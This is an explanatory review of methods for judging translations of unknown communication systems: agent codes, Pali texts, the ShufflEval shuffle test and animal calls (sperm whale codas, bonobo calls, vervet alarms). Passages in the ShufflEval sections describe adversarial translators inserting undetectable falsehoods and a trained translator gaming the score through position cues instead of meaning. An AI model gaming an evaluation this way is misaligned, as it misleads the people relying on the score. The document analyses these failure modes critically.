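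The method beat the alternatives when the agents described colours and birds, but the driving game was harder. A simulated human listener had to say which of two situations a message came from. With belief-matched translations it was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random translations and 45% for the phrases that people used most often in the same situations. Agents reading each other's messages were right 85% of the time. In actual driving, cars completed the task almost as often with random translations (64% of games) as with belief-matched ones (67%), so completing it was very weak evidence that the cars had understood each other.

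Andreas and colleagues say they had no parallel data, but *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) describes the same work as relying on it. Both descriptions are understandable, because nobody had paired agent messages with English sentences, but the researchers had transcripts of people playing the same games and knew the situation behind every message, whether it came from an agent or a person.

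### Translating agent codes without pairs

Levy and colleagues removed that link. In their games, a sender looks at a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64, which a receiver uses to pick the photograph out of ten. The translator received a collection of messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no information about which messages and captions went together. It learned by denoising and back-translation, as the French–English systems did. The researchers then compared each translation with five human captions of the photograph and kept the best match.

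The four games differed in how they chose the nine wrong photographs:

| Wrong photographs | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU of translations |
|---|---|---|
| Each from a different category | 78.4% | 9.21 |
| Same category as the target | 70.5% | 7.41 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 |
| Same broad group, such as animals | 77.4% | 6.08 |

Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the translator was getting some information from the trained codes. Levy and colleagues suggest that the first game gave the best translations because it rewards agents for signalling what kind of thing a photograph shows, which captions also do. The broad-group game produced the most varied messages and the least translatable code. Harder tasks did not consistently make the code more like English.

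All these scores are low. To see what they mean in practice, the researchers ran the same system on Chinese captions, where it scored 5.65. A system scoring in this range can get even the animal in a caption wrong: it translated two zebras strolling on grassland as a herd of elephants walking across a green field. On a separate measure of how well text fits a picture, the best group of translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for human captions. The translations therefore closed less than a third of the gap between the untrained agents and the human captions.

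The English captions also came from the same collection of photographs that the agents saw. The translator had learned to write plausible captions for such pictures, and in one case it added a computer mouse that wasn't there. Scoring each translation against captions of the wrong photograph would be a useful further null test, since many captions share stock phrases.

### Agents that named noise

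Symbols in a code may correlate with the categories of objects in photographs without referring to them. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender used one of 100 symbols to tell a receiver which of two pictures was the target. The two pictures always showed different kinds of object, such as a beaver and a bayonet, so the symbols could plausibly have been names for those kinds.

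The researchers then replaced the pictures with random numbers. Agents trained on photographs still picked the right target 95% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In a second version of the game, the two agents had trained on different photographs of the same kinds of object, to encourage them to communicate about general categories such as beavers. These agents picked the right target 87% of the time when given random numbers.

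The agents' internal representations had a correlation of 0.98 with each other in the first game, but only 0.33 with the image features they started from. Their representations of two similar photographs of avocados were far apart, while those of a cabin in a field and a telephone were close together. When the researchers swapped which of two noise patterns was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. This suggests that a symbol meant something like "the one with more of this feature", for some feature a person wouldn't recognize. *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) points out that agents can win such games by computing a kind of fingerprint of the image, perhaps from individual pixels.

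A translator trained only on photographs and captions could learn to translate some of these symbols as "beaver" and be right fairly often. Given a message about visual noise, it would presumably still produce a caption for a photograph. Bouchacourt and Baroni could expose this mistake because they could show the agents noise, which no caption describes.

### An error signal for Pali

Withheld human translations can also help calibrate a warning signal for translations that nobody has checked. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models translate 15,493 passages with published English translations from Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Metzger used the published translations to help identify which outputs contained errors, but not to compute the warning signals. A signal that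 finds the errors in these outputs could help scholars choose which machine translations to review when no human translation exists.

Three stronger models compared 3,000 of the outputs with the Pali and the human translation, and by majority vote found major errors in 207. Metzger then tested five signals. The best was a score from 0 to 100 that the same three models gave each output without seeing the human translation. Reviewing the worst-scoring 10% caught 81.6% of the major errors, and reviewing 20% caught 94.7%. When outputs were instead ranked by translating the English back into Pali and comparing it with the original, reviewing the worst 20% caught 67.1%. That was slightly worse than a score based on how unusual the Pali was and how much the three translations disagreed, so back-translation added little.

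Because the same models supplied both the labels and the winning scores, both may have missed the same errors. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore labelled 500 outputs by hand. The chance that a major error ranked as riskier than another output fell from 97% to 92%. The share of major errors in the worst-scoring 10% fell much further, to 47.3%, but even a perfect signal would have caught only 55%. Metzger had chosen many difficult cases, so the set contained 91 major errors, and 10% of the set is only 50 outputs.

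The larger problem is that the signal needs a judge that reads Pali well. When models about as strong as the translators did the scoring, the 92% fell to 79%. Anyone who already translates with the best available model has no stronger one to check the translation. The judges may also have seen the published online translation of the test passages in training, so their scores could be less reliable on untranslated passages. Metzger leaves testing the method on Latin, Greek or Sanskrit to future work. The method has no obvious use for Linear A, which no judge can read.

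### How far a good record carries over

A method's performance on known languages is evidence of how it will perform on an unknown one only if the languages are alike in the ways that matter to the method. Deciphered scripts are a biased sample. Scholars could read Ugaritic and Linear B because both record languages with well-understood relatives, so a test set of deciphered scripts leaves out the kind nobody has managed to read. The Long Now Foundation's *The Codes AI Can't Crack* notes that the known inscriptions in scripts such as Linear A and Easter Island's Rongorongo number in the thousands or sometimes the hundreds, and that in most cases nobody knows what language they record.

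Researchers can reduce the bias by making the known language harder to decipher. In the Gothic experiment, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 4.6% when word divisions were removed and more distant relatives were used. Someone with a program for Linear A could cut the Linear B tablets down to the size of the Linear A corpus, take Greek off the list of candidate languages, and see whether the program still reported a match.

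Such tests are better for ruling methods out than for recommending them. A program that cannot use Old English to decipher Gothic is unlikely to decipher Linear A, but one that can might still depend on the two languages being related, and the language of Linear A has no known relative. A practice test for sperm whale calls is hard even to design, because nobody knows whether the calls contain anything like words, or which known system they resemble.

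## The shuffle test: judging a translator by its output alone

Researchers who cannot design a practice test for whale calls can still examine the English that a whale translator produces. Sensible English is weak evidence of a correct translation, because a language model can write it from almost any input. In October 2025, Paradise and colleagues proposed ShufflEval, which tests how well separately translated turns of a conversation fit together. Each turn is translated without access to the others. A second language model, the judge, then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns in a random order and picks the version that makes more sense.

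Suppose one whale asks whether anyone has seen the calf, another answers that she is at the reef, the first says it will go there, and the second asks it to wait. Someone given these four turns in shuffled order could work out the original order. If a translator works on one turn at a time and its translations consistently fit together best in the order the whales called, that is hard to explain unless the translator got some information from the calls.

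### How the score works

Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be the turns, $y$ their translations in the original order, and $y_\pi$ the same translations in a random order $\pi$. Let $J(a,b)$ be 1 if the judge prefers $a$ when $a$ comes first in the prompt and $b$ second, and 0 if it prefers $b$. The loss of a translator $f$ is

$$\ell(f) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{x,\pi}\left[\frac{J(y, y_\pi) + 1 - J(y_\pi, y)}{2}\right],$$

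which is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the shuffled version. The score is $1 - \ell(f)$.

The formula counts each pair of texts twice, once with the true order first and once with it second, because some judges favour whichever text comes first. Several models that Paradise and colleagues tried chose the first text 60–70% of the time. GPT-4.1-nano did so 99.9% of the time, and they dropped it. A judge that always picks the first text gives every translator an average score of exactly 0.5 across the two presentations.

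A translator that ignores the whales and writes each turn independently also scores 0.5 on average. Nothing connects its turns to their positions, so the true order is equivalent to a random shuffle, and the judge will pick it half the time however good the English is. The shuffled versions therefore serve as a null test.

Fluency cancels out because both versions contain the same turns. This is easiest to see if the judge simply picks the text to which a language model assigns the higher probability $p$. We can split that probability into two parts:

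$$\log p(y) = \sum_i \log p(y_i) + C(y).$$

The sum measures how plausible each turn is alone. Shuffling the turns changes only $C(y)$, which measures how much likelier the turns become when they appear together in a given order.

A modest score can rule out pure invention. If the judge compares each of 100 conversations with one shuffled version and picks the true order 65 times, the probability of doing that well by luck is about 0.2%. But a translator could reach that score by getting a few words right and inventing the rest.

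A score of 0.5 is much harder to interpret. Shuffling hardly changes the cows' repeated "I'm here. Where are you?", so a perfect translator and one that made everything up would both score about 0.5. Two types of coda (a short pattern of clicks) make up about two thirds of sperm whale recordings (Maier, 2026, *Listening to the Deep*), so real whale exchanges may be closer to the cows' exchange than to the search for the calf.

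### Why each turn has to be translated alone

Goldwasser and colleagues had already suggested treating the translators of separate paragraphs as isolated adversaries. Each one knows the correct translation of its own paragraph and tries to replace it with something false while keeping the whole text plausible. Suppose only the first adversary changes "reef" to "ocean basin". GPT-3 assigns its paragraph about the same probability as the correct one, roughly $10^{-18}$, so nobody could catch the lie by reading that paragraph alone. But the next paragraph mentions sea turtles at the reef, and when both paragraphs are taken together, the false version is about 10,000 times less probable than the true one. The first adversary could not prepare for this because it did not know what the second paragraph would say.

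A translator that reads the whole text doesn't have this problem. It can invent a coherent story, and the judge will prefer the order in which the translator wrote it. GPT-4 turned a whole Santali article about a railway into an orderly essay on religion. When it got the paragraphs separately, it wrote paragraphs that make no sense in any order, about a famine in Lanka, a day commemorating missing people, the history of dreams, constitutional reform in Bihar, a festival at which rule-breakers turn into turtles, and a poor man's money worries.

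Translating each turn in isolation puts honest translators at a disadvantage. People often leave out what the previous turn has made clear, so a turn such as "Not there, the other one" may have no good translation by itself. A correct translator might have to leave out the links between turns that the judge needs. Paradise and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the communication can be divided into segments and translated one segment at a time. Nobody knows whether sperm whale codas can be divided this way.

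Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. The Wikipedia articles in the experiments were created after June 1, 2024, but this seems to apply to the source-language articles, and the English versions could be older. A model that recognized a couple of names in one paragraph might then fill in the rest from an English article in its training data. It would do the same for the next paragraph, and the translated paragraphs would fit together well. This could not happen with whales, so the method may look somewhat better on Wikipedia than it would on whale communication.

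### Finding a judge

Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced the shuffle test in 2008, before it was used on translations. They used it to test programs that measure coherence, meaning how well the parts of a text hang together. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021), Laban, Dai and colleagues trained a language model directly on the task and reached 97.8% accuracy on newspaper articles. They thought accuracy this high probably meant the model had learned to recognize signs of shuffling without learning much about coherence, so they recommended using only judges that have had no training on shuffled text.

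Shuffling larger blocks of sentences made the task harder for GPT-2, an early language model. As the blocks grew from one sentence to five, its average accuracy fell from 94.5% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on stories from Reddit fell to 53.8%. People's accuracy stayed at around 95% on the newspaper articles. If ShufflEval used a judge that does poorly with paragraphs, a good translation could score badly.

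Newer models are much better at recognizing the correct order of paragraphs. Paradise and colleagues tested this without any translation, using the first six paragraphs of each of 100 English Wikipedia articles. They asked each model to tell the real order from ten random ones. GPT-3.5 was right 61% of the time and GPT-5 96%.

Asking for a direct comparison also seems to matter. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) assembled Korean documents from sentences and paragraphs by different translation systems, so names and levels of politeness could change from one to the next. Professional translators gave these mixed documents an average score of 86.9 out of 100, slightly above the 86.1 for documents by a single system. None of 14 automatic measures penalized the mixed documents either. But when three readers saw a mixed passage beside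 a consistent one and were asked which came from a single translator, they chose correctly 87.3% of the time. People can evidently notice incoherence without lowering their scores for it, so asking a judge to choose between two versions is probably more informative than asking it to grade one.

### Fifteen translators and twenty languages

To test whether ShufflEval measures translation quality, Paradise and colleagues compared it with the usual method, which uses a reference text, in ten languages with small Wikipedias: Abkhazian, Dhivehi, Khmer, Lao, Moroccan Tamazight, Sanskrit, Santali, Tulu, Uighur and Yakut. From each they took the first six paragraphs of ten articles that also had an English version. Fifteen language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated every paragraph separately. The researchers then computed a ShufflEval score for each translated article, using ten random orders,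 and had a model grade the translation from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the English article.

They also wanted languages less like human ones, so they had GPT-5 invent ten, each spoken by an alien species. The speakers of Sidiku are shards of rock that share one mind and communicate through tremors, in chords instead of sequences of words. The speakers of Tuliq communicate through rock using neutrinos. GPT-5 wrote ten texts of 6 to 20 sentences in each language, with English translations. The models translated these texts one sentence at a time.

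| | Wikipedia languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translators | 15 | 13 |
| Correlation of the two scores across translators | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Correlation across languages | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The first correlation compares each translator's average ShufflEval score with its average grade against the English articles. The second does the same for each language. For single articles, the correlation was only 0.54 over all 1,500 combinations of article and translator, so the ShufflEval score accounts for less than a third of the variation in the grade.

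Paradise and colleagues suggest that averaging removes noise. The noise arises because the English articles are not exact translations of the others, the grades are imprecise, and each article gets only ten shuffles. If a translator's true score on an article is 0.8, a score based on ten independent comparisons will typically be off by about 0.13, even without the other two sources of noise. The translators' averages ran from roughly 0.8 to 0.95, so the typical error on one article is nearly as large as the gap between the best translator and the worst. Averaging over 100 articles reduces that error to about 0.013.

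Articles also differ in how much their order matters. A biography has a natural order, but an article describing six unrelated villages does not, so even a perfect translation of it would score near 0.5. This makes scores hard to compare between articles. The effect largely cancels out when comparing translators, because they all translated the same 100 articles, but less so when comparing languages, because each language had its own ten. The correlation of 0.86 is also imprecise because it is based on only ten languages, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.97.

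ShufflEval may be able to rank translators when there is plenty of text, but a biologist can't use it to check whether the translation of a particular whale conversation is right. Its scores are also not percentages of correctness. The weakest translators on Wikipedia averaged roughly 0.8 on ShufflEval but scored only about 30 out of 100 when graded against the English articles.

I'd expect—

a sceptic might say—much the same ranking from a list of release dates. All fifteen translators are OpenAI models, and newer ones tend to be better at nearly everything, so any measure that rises with general ability would correlate well with translation quality. The correlations across languages don't have this weakness. A comparison of translators of the same age, some of them deliberately damaged, would be more convincing than the 0.96.

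The invented languages are also less alien than they sound. GPT-5 wrote the languages, the texts and the reference translations, was one of the translators, and judged the results, so patterns in its output could have raised the agreement at several points. The texts in one language, Talhi, even contained their own English translations until the researchers removed them. More importantly, every translator received a description of the language and its speakers of 67,000 to 88,000 characters, while nobody has a grammar of sperm whale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were excluded because they couldn't process prompts that long. The experiment therefore supports using ShufflEval to rank translators that already have some information about the language, but provides little evidence about whether anyone could build such a translator for whales.

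### Wrong translations that pass

Paradise and colleagues point out that a bad translator could get a perfect score if every segment began with a number and the numbers increased. It could translate the numbers correctly and get everything else wrong. They add that anyone who read the output would notice. That is true of numbers, but other clues to order are less obvious. Suppose whales' calls grow fainter as the animals swim apart, and a translator renders loud calls as greetings and faint ones as farewells. The judge would put the greetings first and the farewells last, and a reader would see nothing odd in the result.

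A translator could also do well on the shuffle test by recognizing the topic of each paragraph and inventing the details, because an encyclopedia article usually moves from an introduction to history and then to the present. Paradise and colleagues warn that staying on topic does not validate a translation.

A researcher could catch some of these translators by replacing the fourth turn of a conversation with the fourth turn of another, instead of shuffling the turns. Greetings would stay at the beginning and farewells at the end, so the judge would favor the true version if the translator had recovered what the whales were discussing, but not if it had recovered only the position of each turn.

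The shuffle test would not catch a consistent swap. In the swamp example, dictionary B gives every animal the wrong name. Suppose one speaker asks whether there is an alligator by the bank, the other replies that it is eating a snake, and the first asks how big the snake is. Dictionary B turns this into a conversation about a snake that is eating a frog, and the order of the turns is just as clear. Translating each turn alone doesn't help, because every turn still uses the same dictionary.

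ShufflEval also discards evidence that could expose the swap. If the translation says a frog swallowed an alligator whole, that sentence appears in both the true order and the shuffled one, so its implausibility cancels out, as its fluency does. Anyone using the test should therefore also check whether the translations are plausible, as Goldwasser and colleagues' method does.

There is a further risk if developers use the score to train translators, which Paradise and colleagues mention as a possible use. They prove that choosing the translator with the lowest average loss on $m$ examples, from a family of $|F|$ candidates, gives a true loss within

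$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|F|/\delta)}{m}}$$

of the best in the family, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The argument works for any loss between 0 and 1, including the shuffle loss. Choosing among 15 translators to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take about 1,140 conversations. But the guarantee is about the loss and not about the meaning. With enough training, a translator might learn to turn any trace of a call's position into "first of all" or "see you tomorrow", much as Laban's model probably learned the signs of shuffling.

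Paradise and colleagues argue that researchers may not need to interact with animals in the early stages of learning to translate, except for fine distinctions, unfamiliar subjects and hypothetical situations. Cordella and Cappelli (2026), in *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, show how much a fine distinction can matter in a toy world of 32 scenes. One invented word meant "red and fast", but the learner saw only the 24 scenes in which "red triangle" would have fitted equally well. A learner that relied on these observations chose "red triangle" in all 50 runs. The observations were designed to fit both meanings, so the failure rate doesn't measure how common such ambiguities are. But a translator with this mistake would use the word consistently, so its conversations could score well on a shuffle test.

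A learner that could also request new scenes eliminated "red triangle" in all 50 runs, after about 41 exchanges on average. It identified the right meaning in 28 runs and left the word unresolved in the other 22. When Cordella and Cappelli removed the distinguishing scenes from the world, even this learner could not identify the right meaning. It listed both meanings in 9 runs and gave no translation in 41.

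## What animal recordings show about meaning

No one has built a whale translator, so the shuffle test has not been tried on one. Researchers have published analyses of animal recordings, but people disagree about how close these come to translation. In November 2026, within two weeks of Euronews calling translation a distant prospect, Pilcher (2026) wrote in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals* that humans were "on the cusp" of conversing meaningfully with other species.

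Part of the disagreement arises because press coverage treats three claims as one: that signals have structure, such as being built from reusable parts; that they correlate with circumstances, such as feeding or diving; and that they mean something to the animals. The first two can be true without the third. Tree rings, for example, have structure and correlate with rainfall so well that scientists use them to reconstruct ancient droughts, but they mean nothing to the trees.

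A click pattern means something to whales only if some whale uses it as information, and recordings rarely show whether one does. Pilcher reports that Laela Sayigh's team found 20 types of whistle that several wild dolphins share. This suggests that the whistles are signals but doesn't show what they are about, so the team then played them to dolphins.

### The sperm whale "alphabet"

Sperm whales exchange codas while socializing and between deep dives. Biologists used to sort codas into types by the number of clicks and the gaps between them, and counted 21 types in the Caribbean. Sharma, Gero and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual and combinatorial structure in sperm whale vocalisations*, analysed 8,719 codas from one clan off Dominica, recorded from at least 60 whales between 2005 and 2018. They replaced the list of types with four features:

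| Feature | What it describes | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Relative spacing of the clicks, ignoring total length | 18 |
| Tempo | Typical total length | 5 |
| Rubato | Gradual lengthening, shortening or neither across successive codas | 3 |
| Ornamentation | An extra click at the end, or none | 2 |

Rubato and ornamentation can be detected only by comparing a coda with its neighbours. Successive codas of the same type from one whale differed in length by 0.05 seconds on average, while randomly paired ones differed by 0.08. Whales also seem to follow each other's rubato, since overlapping codas from two whales were closer in length (0.099 seconds apart) than their types alone would predict (0.129). After a coda with an extra click, another whale was somewhat more likely to join in, pause or fall silent. This hints that listeners react to the extra click, but some other event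 may have prompted both the click and the change in behaviour.

The four features allow $18 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 540$ combinations, or about 9.1 bits per coda, compared with 4.4 bits for 21 types. These figures are upper limits, which whales would reach only by using every combination or type equally often. Sharma and colleagues found 143 combinations in frequent use, which lowers the limit to 7.2 bits. Usage is also very uneven. If two of the 21 types make up about two thirds of all codas, the types carry at most 3 bits per coda.

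A signal can also have the capacity to carry information without carrying a message. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains 226 bits of information but is not about anything. Sharma and colleagues call their scheme a "phonetic alphabet", by analogy with the chart of human speech sounds, but those sounds have no meanings of their own. A waltz, like a coda, has rhythm, tempo, rubato and ornaments, but it doesn't convey facts such as the location of a calf. Sharma and colleagues say they studied structure, not semantics, and the "contextual" in their title refers to neighbouring codas, not to what the whales were doing. In *Exploring statistical relations between coda sequences of Dominica sperm whale pairs*, Assayag, Gero and colleagues (2026) have since looked for dependencies across longer exchanges, which is also a question about structure.

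### Vowels, echoes or excitement

Sharma's features describe only the number and timing of clicks. Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025), in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, examined the frequencies within each click, using 1,375 codas from whales that wore recording tags. When they cut out the silence between clicks and joined the clicks together, they could see two kinds of coda. The clicks in one kind have a single strong frequency below 10 kHz, at about 5.8 kHz, while those in the other have two, at about 3.8 and 6.6 kHz. Such frequencies distinguish vowels in human speech, so the researchers named the two kinds *a*-codas and *i*-codas.

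In 78% of codas, all the clicks were of one kind. If each click in a five-click coda had an independent 35% chance of being *i*-like, only about 12% of codas would be uniform, so the pattern isn't random. Beguš and colleagues add that an outside cause would also have mixed the two kinds within codas, but a cause that changes slowly might not. A coda lasts less than two seconds, and a whale's depth and level of excitement may change little in that time.

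Depth affects the sound, presumably because water pressure squeezes the air in the whale's nose. The correlation between depth and the strongest frequency was 0.59, so depth accounts for about a third of the variation in that frequency. But depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both kinds of coda occur at various depths, and one whale produced a coda with falling frequencies and then one with rising frequencies during the same descent.

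The measurements left room for human judgment. One author labelled the codas by eye, and the team then chose the settings for the automatic analysis, whale by whale, that best matched those labels, so the resulting agreement of 80–100% is not independent confirmation. The team also excluded three whales with no *i*-codas, saying they had few codas overall, although one had 34. Even so, the pattern held up in *How articulate are the whales*, a post on the forum LessWrong that reanalysed the published data. Its writer expected the two kinds to disappear under other settings, but at least 90% of the peak counts stayed the same for more than half of the settings tried.

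The dispute is therefore mostly about what causes the pattern. In Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, the biologist Luke Rendell calls the comparison with vowels "completely nonsense". Each click is a rapid series of pulses, which can create ripples in a recording that look much like the pattern. The LessWrong post attributes the pattern to interference between the direct sound and an echo inside the whale's head, and argues that no muscle could reshape a five-millisecond click. Commenters replied that a whale could set the shape of its nose before a coda and hold it. This seems right for uniform codas, so a whale could control an echo inside its head.

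Stephanie King, another biologist, suggested to Science News that the pattern reflects arousal. Shane Gero of Project CETI, a co-author of the study, agreed that it might encode emotional state. Other whales could then infer an excited whale's mood from its clicks, as people do from a shaky voice, even if the clicks don't work like vowels.

Rendell also objected that there is no evidence of whales responding to the difference. The paper's transcripts of two stretches of dialogue between a whale called Pinchy and an untagged partner allow a rough check. In 17 cases, the two whales produced codas within a second of each other and the transcript gives a definite vowel for both. The vowels matched in 10 of these cases, compared with about 8 expected by chance given how often each whale used each vowel. This small sample doesn't clearly show that the whales copied each other's vowels, though they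 could be responding in some other way.

A follow-up study from April 2026 covered over 1,100 codas from 15 whales, according to *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (Kemeny, 2026). The most common rhythm was split evenly between the two vowels, while other rhythms mostly had *a*. According to the abstract, reproduced in *CETI / SETI* (Cowing, 2026), *a*-codas are generally longer, *i*-codas come in short and long versions, and an odd click at the edge of a coda often matches the coda next to it. The researchers compare this last pattern to coarticulation, the way neighbouring speech sounds blend.

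These regularities make a pure recording fault less likely, since the fault would have to depend on the rhythm. They fit the arousal theory better. An excited whale might change the rhythm, length and frequencies of its codas together, and a click at the edge of a coda might match the next coda because the whale's state was already changing. Coarticulation in people is largely a by-product of moving the mouth, so finding it in whales would be evidence about how they make sounds. In Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*, Beguš says that nobody knows for certain whether the vowels carry meaning.

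### Correlating bonobo calls with events

David Gruber, who founded Project CETI, told Kemeny that the team was starting to predict simple behaviours such as diving from the whales' voices. Such predictions could be accurate even if the whales said nothing about diving, because a program that analyses frequencies might partly be detecting how depth affects the air in a whale's nose.

The most thorough recent study of correlation is *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025), which examines whether bonobos combine calls into larger meanings. According to Zimmer's (2025) New York Times report, Berthet made 400 hours of recordings in the Democratic Republic of Congo, capturing 567 single calls and 425 pairs. For every call, she filled in a 336-item checklist that included what had just happened, what the caller was doing and how others reacted.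 She later sorted the calls by ear into a dozen types.

The analysis adapts word embeddings, treating two calls as similar if they occurred in similar circumstances rather than in similar texts. This gave every call a position on a five-dimensional map. The analysis then tested whether a pair of calls had a different position from either call alone, whether that position was still related to both calls, and whether it differed from the result of adding them. The phrase "bad dancer" would pass the last test because it doesn't describe a bad person who also dances. Four pairs passed the first two tests and so counted as combinations, and three of them also passed the third.

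The map consists of coordinates, and people supplied the English translations. In Scientific American's *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*, Berthet roughly translates the call known as a peep as "I would like to..." and a whistle as something like "let's stay together." An earlier study, *Functional flexibility in wild bonobo vocal behaviour*, found peeps during feeding, travel, rest, aggression, alarm, nesting and grooming. "I would like to..." is vague enough to fit all of these contexts. Bonobos use a peep followed by a whistle around sex and displays of dominance, but Berthet says the team isn't sure what the combination means.

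This method could suggest that calls combine meanings when they don't. Suppose an observer filled in a checklist of the circumstances for every cough and sneeze in a town. Coughs would often occur near smoke and sneezes near cats, but the two together would occur mostly among people in bed with a cold. The pair might well land somewhere on the map that could not be predicted from either sound alone, even though nobody was combining meanings. Bonobo calls are surely more communicative than sneezes, but this test alone does not establish that. The checklist also records how other bonobos reacted, which is some evidence about listeners, but they may have been reacting to an event such as a falling tree rather than to the call.

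The cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips makes a similar objection in Scientific American. He argues that bacteria, which signal with combinations of molecules, seem to meet most of the same criteria. He says he would take the result more seriously if the method found nothing in bacteria, which would be a null test. Simon Townsend, a co-author of the study, doubts that the method would find much there, but nobody has reported trying it. The linguist Shane Steinert-Threlkeld suggested to Zimmer that a computer could learn the meanings of single calls and then predict the meanings of pairs it was not trained on. That would be a harder test than describing pairs the method has already mapped.

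In the meantime, some researchers already treat the question as settled. *Utterance evolution*, a 2026 review, lists the bonobo pairs among "meaning-bearing call combinations".

### Categories that people bring

Before analyzing any recording, researchers must decide what counts as one signal. For decades, most whale researchers transcribed only the number and timing of clicks, so *a*- and *i*-codas with the same timing received the same symbol. A translator working from those transcripts would miss the difference, even if it matters to whales. Denise Herzing, who has studied dolphins for over 40 years, told Science News that removing the silences between clicks gives people a different way to listen, but that nobody knows whether it reflects what whales hear.

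Labels for behaviour can be just as crude. *Inconsistent effects of components as evidence for non-compositionality in chimpanzee face-gesture combinations* classed approaching and grooming as friendly responses, and both ignoring and attacking as unfriendly. If a gesture meant "leave me alone", being ignored would be a success, yet it would get the same label as an attack.

The bonobo checklist is far more detailed, but it still includes only what a person in the forest can notice and thinks worth recording. A call about a faint smell or a quarrel from the previous week might correlate with nothing on the list. It might also correlate with an item that happened to accompany its real subject, which would lead researchers to give it the wrong meaning. The problem is worse for sperm whales. A tag can record depth and movement, and a boat crew can see which whales are at the surface, but neither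 can show what a whale has just perceived with its sonar.

### What the animal sound models can do

Large models trained on animal sound inherit these categories. NatureLM-audio, which the Earth Species Project introduced in 2024, takes a recording and a question in English and answers in text. Its developers scored it on tasks whose answers people already know, such as naming the species (including species left out of its training), describing a recording, and telling a young bird from an adult. The model learned from recordings paired with human labels, so a correct answer shows that it can apply a human category to a sound. If it answers "alarm call", it is repeating the labellers' interpretation of similar sounds, not translating the call.

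DolphinGemma, which Google announced in April 2025, learns from recordings by Herzing's Wild Dolphin Project to predict the next sound in a sequence of dolphin vocalizations. Success at this task shows that the sequences have structure. Text models learn in the same way, but people can read their output and judge whether it makes sense, which nobody can do for synthetic whistles.

WhAM, a late-2025 model from Project CETI, can turn other sounds into synthetic codas. Its developers measured how closely the results resembled real codas, asked experts to listen to them, and tested whether the model's internal representations could identify a coda's rhythm, vowel or social group. Turning a sound into convincing clicks changes its acoustic style and requires no knowledge of what the original sound or the clicks convey.

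An older CETI model prompted the search for vowels. In *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026) trained one network to turn a five-bit code and random numbers into imitation codas, a second to tell these from 2,209 real ones, and a third to recover the code from the sound. The first network therefore had to make realistic codas that also carried information. They then set each part of the code far outside its normal range and measured what changed in the codas. One part mainly controlled the number and regularity of clicks, which biologists already considered important. Two others controlled the average frequency and how much it varied within a coda.

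The network also produced codas with more clicks than any in its training data, and these were more regular, as real long codas are. It had evidently learned something about how codas are built. But its training required it to store a code in some feature of the sound, whether or not whales do the same. A network trained on diesel engine knocking would also have to store a code in some feature, so training one would be a useful null test. The researchers could also detect only the features they had thought to measure, and they state that their causal claims apply to the model and not to whale behaviour.

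## Playback experiments: testing meaning on the listener

A monkey that hears another monkey's leopard alarm can often see the leopard too, so when it runs up a tree, it could be reacting to the call or to the leopard. In a playback experiment, researchers play the recorded call when no leopard is nearby. If the call means "leopard" to monkeys, they should act as if one were there.

If monkeys climb a tree when they hear the call, this is evidence that it means "leopard" only if other readings of the call predict a different response. Monkeys might climb a tree after any loud noise, or after any call that frightens them. Playback experiments differ mainly in how many of these rival readings they can rule out.

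### Alarm calls without a predator

Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. According to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, for over a decade most researchers took the calls for emotional outbursts and assumed that the monkeys were responding to the predator itself. Seyfarth, Cheney and Marler (1980), in *Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, played the calls from a hidden speaker with no predator present. The recordings sounded like "a monkey in a tin can", according to a recollection quoted by Fischer, but the monkeys still ran into trees after leopard alarms, looked up after eagle alarms and looked down after snake alarms.

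Each call served as the comparison for the other two. If the calls conveyed only the caller's level of fear or urgency, they should have produced stronger and weaker versions of one response. Looking up and looking down are different responses, so a single scale of arousal or urgency can't explain the result.

The playback results also fit other interpretations of the calls. In *Animal linguistics*, Suzuki (2021) notes that the calls could express different kinds of fear, as Darwin had suggested. They could also be commands, such as "climb" and "look up". A monkey would climb a tree whether it believed there was a leopard, caught the caller's leopard-specific fear, or obeyed the command "climb".

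The translation may also depend on who is calling. Adult vervets call mainly at leopards, martial eagles and pythons, but infants give eagle alarms to many birds and leopard alarms to various mammals, so "eagle" is too specific a translation of an infant's eagle alarm. Researchers also cannot assume that other species have such calls. Snowdon's review of later work reports clear evidence of predator-specific alarms in only a few other species.

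### Testing whether two calls mean the same

In 1988 Cheney and Seyfarth published a test of whether vervets classify calls by sound or by something else. Vervets have two calls for encounters with other groups, a "wrr" and a "chutter", which sound quite different. The researchers played one monkey's wrr repeatedly when no other group was near, until the listeners largely stopped responding. The listeners then mostly ignored the same monkey's chutter too. But monkeys that had grown used to one caller's false leopard alarms still responded to its eagle alarms.

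If the listeners had been comparing only sounds, they should have treated the chutter as new. A general loss of arousal can't explain the result either, because it would have weakened their response to eagle alarms as well. The listeners also still responded to a chutter from a different monkey. They seem to have learned that one caller was unreliable about one subject.

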